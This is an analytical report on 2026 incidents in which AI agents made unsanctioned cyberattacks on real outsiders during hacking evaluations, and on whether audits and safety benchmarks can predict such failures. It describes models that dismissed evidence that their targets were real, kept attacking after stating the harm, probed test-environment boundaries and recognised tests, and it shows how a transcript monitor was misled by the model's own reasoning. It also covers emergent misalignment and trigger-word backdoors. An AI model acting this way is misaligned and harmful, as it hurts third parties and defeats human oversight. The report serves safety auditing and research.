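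Anthropic warns against reading its percentages as forecasts. The auditor model's attempts to draw out bad behaviour probably raised the rates, and nobody knows how often similar conditions arise in real use. In every harmful run, the tested model had also concluded that something about the situation was fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it accepted the infrastructure as real but took the people for bots or actors.

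The environment was simulated, so these conclusions were correct and the behaviour is less alarming than the same actions on the real internet. But Mythos 5 had wrongly reached the same conclusion during the real attack. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model has stated that it is in a simulation.

The low rates also need careful interpretation. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but in its written reasoning it mostly cited practical obstacles rather than the limits of the task or the harm to others. A more capable model with the same attitude might overcome those obstacles. The newer Claude models often suspected that they were in an alignment test, whereas Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better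 alignment and how much from recognising the test.

### Where the checks lost the failure

Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present." The auditing missed the failure mainly because no test created the condition that triggered it and nobody noticed the attacks in transcripts the company already had. Sampling and scoring made detection even less likely.

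Anthropic attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and to recklessness, a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Earlier system cards had described milder forms of both. For example, Claude Fable 5 had justified fixing prices in a simulated business after calling the practice unethical, and Mythos Preview had searched for users' credentials.

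An auditor who compared the system cards with a list of failure types could have marked both tendencies as covered. But Anthropic had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. It also hadn't closely tracked biased reasoning or measured it across training runs. Both tendencies were therefore covered better in documents than in tests, as were many items in the EU Code.

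This combination isn't obvious because it requires several features at once, but each one is fairly ordinary. Targets go offline, administrators leave connections open, and designers make exercises realistic on purpose. A tester who had spent years repairing broken exercises might well have thought of combining them.

All four cases happened in exercises that Anthropic regularly runs to measure a model's hacking ability before release, so the company's own test records contained the attacks. An auditor who looked only at whether the model retrieved the hidden data would have learned nothing about what it did to outsiders in the process.

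The process evidence was misleading. According to the prompts, there was no internet access, and both companies believed this. If an auditor had asked whether the test environment was sealed, each company would have honestly but incorrectly answered yes.

Reading the transcripts might not have been enough either. When Anthropic later ran one of its monitors for stored transcripts on the Mythos 5 case, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. It had treated everything as simulated because of the model's written reasoning. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the prompts, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. An audit that uses a language model as its grader could make the same mistake.

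People can also give too much weight to a model's explanations. In July, Anthropic judged the cases to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, partly because the models had written that they were in a simulation. It withdrew that judgement in September, after showing separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from the incident on its own. The copies classified 79% of the pieces as coming from real systems, whereas the model's reasoning during the incident had clearly done so for only 1%.

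Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company monitored some high-risk evaluations but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. If reviewers had read a random 1% of the 141,006 runs, they would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six bad ones. Reading 10% would have raised the chance to 47%. A reviewer who selected runs where the target had gone offline or the model had contacted an outside address would have needed to read far fewer.

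Training records contained a related warning sign. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model did something reckless, dishonest or destructive on a fake website and justified it by saying the site was simulated. A random sample of 1,000 episodes would have had a 22% chance of including at least one such episode. Because the site really was simulated, a reviewer might not have thought the episode worth reporting.

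A single good run can also mislead. In July, Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that the internal research model had stopped when it recognised a real company. But when investigators replayed the transcript from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the original decision may have been lucky.

Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that reward a model for accepting that it can't complete a blocked task and one without them. The version without the exercises scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found this version much more usable, so it became Mythos 5.

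Anthropic now thinks it was a mistake to leave out the exercises. Its investigators later compared Mythos 5 with a version that had more of this training, using 12 scenarios designed to bring out biased reasoning. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, Mythos 5 averaged 4.1 and the other version 2.8. Broader tests before release had shown only a small difference.

Usability had in effect made up for a slightly lower alignment score. A gate strict enough to prevent this would probably have rejected many sound models too. Measuring biased reasoning separately, with enough runs to distinguish a real decline from noise, would have been more useful.

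### Faults that a process checklist could catch

The exercises also had operational faults, which are much easier to check for. Anthropic had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks partners to verify before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, confirm that the task is solvable, set explicit limits and monitor the model in real time. It also asks them to write those limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a statement that there is no internet access may be false.

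An audit could turn these lessons into practical checks:

| Fault | A check that could have revealed it |
|---|---|
| An open connection that nobody knew about | Try to reach an outside address from inside the exercise |
| A target that shut down after 24 hours | Confirm that the task remains solvable for the longest permitted run |
| A command for giving up that didn't work | Try the command |
| A prompt that set no limits | Read the prompt and look for permitted targets and forbidden actions |
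| No monitor able to stop a run | Stage a forbidden action and see whether the run stops |

None of these checks requires advanced AI research, and some would take only minutes. But an auditor whose checklist allowed a written assurance would have missed the open connection, because the people who gave the assurance were mistaken.

AISI would have correctly answered a checklist question about its open internet connection, and the auditor might have accepted the connection because such access was common in cyber evaluations. AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not reconsider soon enough as models became more capable. A better question is when someone last approved the access and for which models.

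Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Better checks could therefore have prevented real harm, which is reason enough to require them. But they could also have left Anthropic unaware of how Mythos 5 behaves when it has an internet connection and no permitted way to finish its task.

### The model's own behaviour

The agents at AISI had open internet access and no cyber filters, which is why the software developer Simon Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising". Those conditions made the attacks possible, but they don't explain why one model took 17 of the 19 actions. The five models other than Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took no unsanctioned actions in a combined 44 runs. That is only about nine runs each, too few to show that they would behave safely, and some may have lacked the skill to carry out an attack.

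The faulty prompts do not fully explain the behaviour either. At AISI, some agents took unsanctioned actions even when they had the instructions needed to solve the task as intended. In Anthropic's re-creation, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in most runs, even though the task had clearly stated limits.

Reminding Mythos 5 of the limits helped only briefly. Anthropic replayed parts of the incident with an added message saying that only named targets were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when this reminder was the latest message it had received, but only 40% of the time when three turns had passed since. An auditor who confirmed that the prompt contained a rule would still need to test whether the model followed it hours later.

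Järviniemi and colleagues tried a stronger version of this experiment. During long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has already done. They edited that summary to add evidence that the software maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise, then used a simulator to supply the results of the model's actions. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even with 16 such edits. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25 samples.

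Yet when asked after about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they had said, when questioned, that an attack would cause real harm. The size of this gap between what the models said and what they did depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

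A model can answer written questions well and then act differently ten hours into a difficult task. This is a serious problem for audits that measure judgement with such questions, like the philosophy exams in Bench-2-CoP.

The behaviour also appeared outside hacking exercises. Anthropic simulated software engineering and data tasks that a model could complete only by probing or crossing the boundary of its test environment. Mythos 5 tried to do so in 59% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in none, and the older Sonnet 4.6 in 70%, although Anthropic wrote in its caption that Mythos 5 was the most likely to do this. A simulated test like this, with no real internet connection, could have revealed the tendency before the incidents.

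Anthropic considers the misbehaviour in its four cases unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is asking Claude to carry out a cyberattack. It also found that the cyber filters on its public models would have blocked the three cases it studied in depth. An auditor assessing the public product should consider those filters, but should also assess the model without them, because some partners and employees use versions with weaker safeguards.

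### Outside reviews and new tests

In September, Anthropic signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four cases, with access to employees and to transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents. The first term was eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR doesn't appear to have published its findings yet. AISI is also sharing its transcripts with METR for an independent review.

METR's shorter review of Anthropic, published in October, was not an investigation of the incidents. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the company's internal report from August. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review but did neither. A reader who knew only that METR had reviewed Anthropic's misalignment risks could easily assume that METR had examined the transcripts.

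*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an outside investigation of the OpenAI case, drew on a total of six days at the company's offices. It found that roughly 700 agents had directly attacked Hugging Face, as reported in the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Earlier accounts had suggested one or two. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*).

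Anthropic has since added some of the missing tests. Its standard pre-release testing now includes misconfigured hacking exercises, tasks that tempt a model to leave its test environment, and a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack. It also plans tests that run for thousands of turns or involve several agents.

AISI used its new simulated exercises on GPT-6 Astra before the model's public release. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model carried out unsanctioned attack activity more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. This time testers found the problem and no one outside the exercise was attacked. But the rate is hard to interpret because in 89% of runs GPT-6 Astra's reasoning correctly described the results it was receiving as fabricated.

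## Whether good scores predict fewer severe failures

Anthropic's pre-release audits did not predict how Mythos 5 would behave with an open internet connection. A defender of principle audits can still argue that ordinary scores are useful, because a developer that documents its data, tests for bias and fixes small errors is probably careful about other things too. Its systems should therefore have fewer severe failures, including kinds that no criterion on the list describes.

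### What would have to be true

This argument works only if careful developers score better than careless ones and build systems that are less likely to have the severe failure in question.

Suppose half of all developers are careful. A certain dangerous flaw exists in 5% of their systems and 15% of careless developers' systems, so 10% of all systems have it. If 90% of careful developers and 30% of careless ones pass the audit, three-quarters of the systems that pass come from careful developers. The chance of the flaw is then 7.5% after a pass and about 14% after a fail.

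No test in this audit looked for the flaw. But a pass is still better evidence than 1,000 clean ordinary tests would be for a one-in-100,000 failure, so the defence is worth taking seriously.

However, this benefit is easily lost. If careless companies hire consultants to complete the paperwork and 80% of those companies pass, a pass lowers the probability only to 9.7%. If care makes no difference to this flaw, the probability stays at 10%. The probability could even rise if the developers with the best records also build the most powerful agents. If 12% of their systems have the flaw as a result, compared with 8% of other developers' systems, a pass would raise the probability to 11% at the original pass rates.

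Little direct evidence shows which of these cases is closest to the truth. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of 210 benchmarks, found that benchmark developers rarely specify what real-world quantity their scores approximate. It warns that scores don't track real harm unless they are calibrated against outcomes in the field. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also concludes that benchmark performance alone doesn't reliably predict how a system behaves in use.

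### Safety scores that track capability

A good safety score may reflect a model's general ability more than its developer's care. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the title word to mean presenting gains in general ability as progress on safety. They combined 26 chat models' results on a dozen capability benchmarks into one capability score per model, which captured 71% of the variation in those results. They then compared the models' ranking on that score with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A rank correlation of 1 means the rankings are the same, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative value means that more capable models tend to do worse on safety.

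| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 0.79 |
| BBQ, clear questions | Bias when the text gives the answer | 0.77 |
| Discrim-Eval | Bias in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Bias when the text gives no answer | −0.37 |
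| MACHIAVELLI | Harmful conduct in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |

The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of only 0.68 with each other, so the first four rows are nearly capability tests. A developer could raise those scores by training a larger model, without taking more care.

Ren and colleagues tentatively distinguish tests of moral knowledge, such as ETHICS, from tests of how a model tends to behave. More capable models did better on the knowledge tests and worse on the behavior tests.

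There is little good evidence that more capable models are less dangerous, so the overlap with capability still matters. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, gave 21 models fictional scenarios in which they could blackmail someone or leak secrets. Models with more academic knowledge tended to behave worse, with a correlation of −0.44. In a larger set of 40 models the correlation was −0.16, so the direction is uncertain. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether agents will use dangerous tools, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between general quality and safety.

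### Whether safety scores rise and fall together

If careful developers do well on everything, a model that scores well on one safety test should usually score well on others. Researchers tested this several times in 2026.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. Benchmarks meant to measure the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently. For bias, refusal and the detection of unsafe content, correlations between such benchmarks were frequently close to zero or negative. Two benchmarks were more likely to agree if both used a language model as the judge than if both were meant to measure the same thing.

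BBQ's accuracy score, often the only bias result that companies report for a new model, had more in common with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

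Desai and colleagues point out that a concept such as bias may have several parts that vary separately, so weak correlations between benchmarks don't prove that the benchmarks are bad. But if two tests of bias rank models differently on safety, neither is likely to predict whether an agent will cause a severe failure, such as emptying a bank account.

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, found somewhat more in common between safety benchmarks. They collected answers from 192 models on eight benchmarks and analysed the 134 models with complete scores. A single factor explained 47% of the differences between models, and three factors explained 77%. The three were strictness in refusing requests, truthfulness, and avoiding harm that depends on context.

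Strictness had a correlation of 0.65 with contextual harm, which is consistent with some developers being more careful overall, but its correlation with truthfulness was only 0.01. Stricter models also refused more harmless requests, so a developer can improve one safety score while making another worse. Strictness itself may not be a single trait, since *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) found that several factors predicted models' answers on one refusal benchmark far better than a single factor did.

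Wang and colleagues compared 18 models on three agent safety benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B scored best at avoiding harmful tasks, but worst at recognising that a harmless record was harmless and second worst at resisting malicious instructions hidden in its data. Its good score may partly reflect limited ability, because the harmful-task benchmark counts a failed attempt as safe.

Scores on that benchmark, AgentHarm, did predict how models responded to a separate set of jailbreaks, with a correlation of 0.72 after Wang and colleagues adjusted for knowledge. Both tests measure whether a model helps with harmful requests. AgentHarm's correlation with blackmail and leaking, which the model does on its own initiative, was only 0.13. None of the three benchmarks had a statistically significant link with blackmail and leaking, but the study had only about a 35% chance of detecting a moderate one.

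The best support for the defence is that some companies seem to produce safer models than others. Among models with similar knowledge, the company that made the model accounted for about 34% of the variation in rank on blackmail and leaking, and 57% on jailbreaks. But the comparison covered only seven companies and fairly common misbehaviour, since the worst model blackmailed or leaked in 85% of its decisions. It also doesn't show that an audit of the companies' practices would have identified the safer ones.

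### Faults that spread

Experiments on training give a more specific reason to think that faults occur together. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't mention them. The model learned to write insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also began to give disturbing answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, to questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of questions it gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original model never did. For the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%.

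Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It did not appear when the training code was secure, or when the user had asked for insecure code for a harmless purpose such as teaching. Betley and colleagues suspect that the model learns from the apparent intent behind the examples. If so, one underlying cause can produce many faults, and the defence depends on this. An auditor who catches a model writing insecure code without disclosing it then has some reason to worry about its behaviour elsewhere.

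In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the experiment on 12 open models and found the effect consistently in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters. They also note that Betley and colleagues chose their main questions partly because the answers were interesting. On a set of 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

Schreiber and Goldstein also found that models usually learned the narrow fault before they became broadly misaligned. In five of the seven training runs that led to broad misalignment, they could avoid it by stopping early, when the model had already learned at least 90% of the insecure coding. Betley and colleagues had doubted that early stopping would work, based on their results with a different model. If Schreiber and Goldstein are right, a model can learn one serious fault almost completely while its answers to other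 questions still look normal.

Broad misalignment may also have little effect on the scores an audit uses. The models that Betley and colleagues trained on insecure code typically still refused openly harmful requests, so they could have scored well on a refusal benchmark. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports on a Llama model trained on risky financial advice. Its rate of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40.7%, but its score on a separate honesty test fell only from 56.3% to 46.2%. An auditor who didn't know the original score would have little reason to find 46.2% alarming.

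The kind of fault also matters. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites earlier findings that training on insecure code tends to make models seek control and violate privacy, while training on incorrect advice leads to directly harmful recommendations. Betley and colleagues also produced models that misbehaved only when a particular word appeared in the user's message. Such a model could pass every criterion in an audit that never used that word.

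These experiments therefore suggest that a bad score is more informative than a good one. An auditor has several chances to notice a fault that has spread, but a severe fault that hasn't spread leaves the other scores unchanged.

### The index ranking and the summer's incidents

The AI Safety Index of July 2026 averages experts' grades for nine companies. These grades can be crudely checked against real events, because the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before any of that summer's incidents with AI agents became public.

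| Company | Index score | Answered the institute's survey | Incident made public that summer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | Yes | None known |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | No | None known |
| xAI | 0.65 | No | None known |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | No | None known |
| Mistral | 0.33 | No | None known |

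The four companies with known incidents have the four highest scores among the nine. If incidents had struck four of the nine at random, the chance of this would be 1 in 126. Taken at face value, this pattern means that companies with high scores are more likely to have severe failures.

Openness can raise both a company's score and its number of known incidents, so a correlation between the two may not reflect how often failures occur. Ten of the index's 37 indicators are about sharing information. Companies that search for incidents and publish what they find also have more known incidents. Anthropic found most of its cases by searching its own records, so a company that never searched might have had nothing to disclose. Four of the five companies that answered the survey had a known incident, compared with none of the four that didn't answer.

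Developers also differ in how much of their models' use they can see. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Mistral objects that the index penalises open models, which customers adapt and run themselves. Whether or not that is true, a developer has no transcripts to search when its models run on someone else's computers. Only a quite capable agent can break into a real company's systems, so weaker models may also have had fewer incidents because they couldn't cause them.

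The reporting gap may widen because Anthropic is setting up a regular process for publishing findings about its models' behaviour that aren't in its system cards. If competitors don't follow, Anthropic's record will look worse than theirs even if its models improve.

Nine companies are also too few to show whether good scores predict fewer severe failures. Wang and colleagues found an apparent trade-off between two safety benchmarks across seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but across 18 models the correlation was 0.02. When they drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

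A fair test would need many more failures. Suppose high-scoring companies have half the failure rate of low-scoring ones, both groups' systems get the same amount of use, and every severe failure is counted. Out of 12 failures, we would expect four among the high scorers and eight among the low scorers. But if scores were unrelated to failure rates, the high scorers would still have four or fewer about 19% of the time. It would take about 30 failures, split ten to twenty, to reduce that chance to 5%. Waiting for 30 severe failures would be too harmful, so researchers will have to rely on near misses and simulations.

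Running the same simulations on every company's models would remove much of the reporting bias. The agent simulations that Anthropic (2026) published that summer covered models from six developers, five of which the index ranks. Simulations covering all nine ranked companies, with scenarios chosen by outside researchers, would be a much better check on the index than a count of disclosures.

### A refinery with falling injury rates

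Other industries have longer records than AI. On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. BP then set up an 11-member panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state. The panel visited the company's five American refineries, interviewed managers and workers, surveyed the workforce and had technical consultants review safety at each site (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007).

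BP had greatly improved its record on personal safety, which covers slips, falls and vehicle accidents. It mistakenly took the declining injury rate as a sign that process safety, which means preventing leaks, fires and explosions, was acceptable too. The panel found serious weaknesses in process safety at all five refineries.

The two kinds of safety can diverge because they have different causes. Better boots and handrails prevent falls but do nothing about a corroded pipe or a broken pressure alarm. Injuries are also common enough to count every month, while a refinery can go for years without an explosion even as its equipment deteriorates. In AI, complaints and factual errors are like injuries, and a developer can't tell from a falling error rate whether its test environments are sealed.

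The panel studied one company after a disaster, and its charter barred it from investigating the cause of the explosion. Its findings show that a company can have a good injury record and poor process safety, but not how often this happens.

The panel found that BP wasn't ensuring timely compliance with its own standards for inspecting equipment, maintaining critical alarms and emergency shutdown devices, and investigating near misses. An auditor could check compliance with all of these standards, so the BP case doesn't count against checklists as such. The CSB, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, urged BP to improve its incident reporting and adopt new indicators of safety performance.

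### A certificate three weeks before a fire

The Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi had passed an audit that covered health and safety before a fire killed nearly 300 workers there on 11 September 2012, though other accounts put the number at over 250. Social Accountability International's *Q & A* (2012) reports that the Italian certifier RINA issued the factory a certificate under SA8000, a workplace standard, on 20 August. Pakistan Today's *Inspectors certified factory as safe before disaster* reports that the certificate covered nine areas, including health and safety, and that many victims were trapped behind locked exits.

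RINA (2018) maintains that the factory met the standard during a two-stage audit but apparently no longer did when the fire broke out. But Clean Clothes Campaign's *Faulty Pakistan factory audit* calls the certification faulty and reports that RINA refused to sign a mediation agreement that would have led to payments to the victims' families.

The auditors missed a danger they could have found by trying the doors if the campaigners are right, while RINA's account would mean that the certificate went out of date within weeks. Neither explanation would reassure a buyer who had relied on the certificate. An AI system can change even faster, because a developer can open a network connection or replace a model in minutes.

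Zaheer (2012), in *Italy-based firm under fire for Karachi factory disaster*, describes SA8000 as a certification granted after an audit of policies, procedures and documentation. Such an audit can confirm that a factory has a rule about exits, but the people in the building determine whether the doors are unlocked on a particular day.

To measure the value of factory safety certificates, researchers would need to compare the rate of fatal fires in certified factories with the rate in similar uncertified ones. A single fire in a certified factory can't show that certificates are worthless, and news reports can't supply the rates because they leave out the certified factories that had no fires.

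### Checklists in the operating theatre

Surgery offers much better data. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has the team stop at set points to confirm details such as the patient's identity and the planned operation. *Adherence to the cardiac surgery checklist decreased mortality at a teaching hospital* describes two studies that compared outcomes before and after hospitals introduced the checklist. Deaths fell by 47% in a 2009 study of eight hospitals, but by only 8.5% in a 2014 study in Ontario. The smaller fall was not statistically significant, though it is compatible with a small real benefit.

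Other results are just as varied. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved by the World Health Organization Surgical Safety Checklist* reviewed 25 studies. In one of them, a US study of 6,935 patients, infections after bowel surgery fell from 24.1% to 11.5%, but none of the other eight outcomes changed significantly, and deaths went from 0.9% to 1%. Even if a checklist had no effect on any of nine independent outcomes, at least one would change significantly by chance about a third of the time.

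Before-and-after studies can mislead because hospitals may improve for other reasons at the same time. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* describes a Scottish study that partly dealt with this by also following patients who had no surgery. The study covered more than five million patients between 2000 and 2014. The checklist was associated with a 36.6% relative fall in surgical deaths, and the non-surgical patients showed no similar improvement. But Scotland had introduced the checklist as part of a wider safety programme, so other parts of that programme may explain some of the fall.

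How staff use the checklist probably explains some of the variation. In *Proceedings from the 10th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination and Implementation*, the organisers of a South Carolina programme acknowledge uneven results across whole populations and argue that the checklist works only if surgical teams change their behaviour. If a nurse ticks the boxes after the operation, the hospital's records will show full compliance even though the checklist did not make the patient safer.

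A surgical checklist also differs from a principle audit in its timing. Someone performs the check just before a mistake would happen, so it can prevent the mistake. An auditor who confirms months later that the hospital has a checklist doesn't prevent anything, and can't tell from the policy alone whether the team paused to use it.

### Which AI hazards suit a checklist

Checklists are most likely to prevent a disaster when people already know how it happens, can verify the preventive step on the spot, and use the list while they do the work. Several, but not all, of the hazards behind the 2026 incidents meet all three conditions.

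| Hazard | Do people know how it happens? | Can someone verify the safeguard on the spot? | Who should use the list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A test environment with an open connection | Yes | Yes, by trying to reach an outside address | The engineer who starts the run |
| A shutdown command that doesn't work | Yes | Yes, by stopping a running agent | The person on call |
| An incident that staff notice but don't report | Yes | Mostly, by sending a practice report | Everyone who runs or monitors agents |
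| A payment agent that pays again when no confirmation arrives | Only once someone has found the fault | Yes, by withholding a confirmation | The team that releases each version |
| An agent that turns reckless late in a long task | Partly | No, it takes many long runs | No list is enough |
| A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test | Partly | No | No list is enough |
| A kind of failure that nobody has imagined | No | No | No list is enough |

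For the first three rows, when the auditor checks matters as much as what the auditor asks. An annual audit could find every test environment sealed a week before an engineer opens one, just as a factory manager can lock an exit after the inspectors leave. The engineer should check that the environment is sealed before every run, and the auditor should examine the logs of those checks and repeat a few without notice.

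A successful shutdown test shows only that the command stops an agent that isn't resisting, on the machine where someone tried it. The command might still fail to reach copies running elsewhere, or people might not notice trouble in time to use it. The person on call should practise with several agents running at once, and the drill should start with an alarm instead of an announcement.

Incident reporting has a bigger gap because staff can report only what they notice. A practice report can confirm that a message reaches the right person within an hour and that this person has the authority to stop the system, but not that staff will notice a failure. Reporting therefore needs to be paired with regular searches of the transcripts.

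Researchers have now described reckless behaviour in long tasks, but it is harder to turn into a checklist item. Mythos 5 could explain that an attack was wrong and then continue with it, so neither a written rule nor a correct answer from the model would be an adequate check. The developer has to run the agent many times, for hours each time, in a simulation of the situation and examine what it does.
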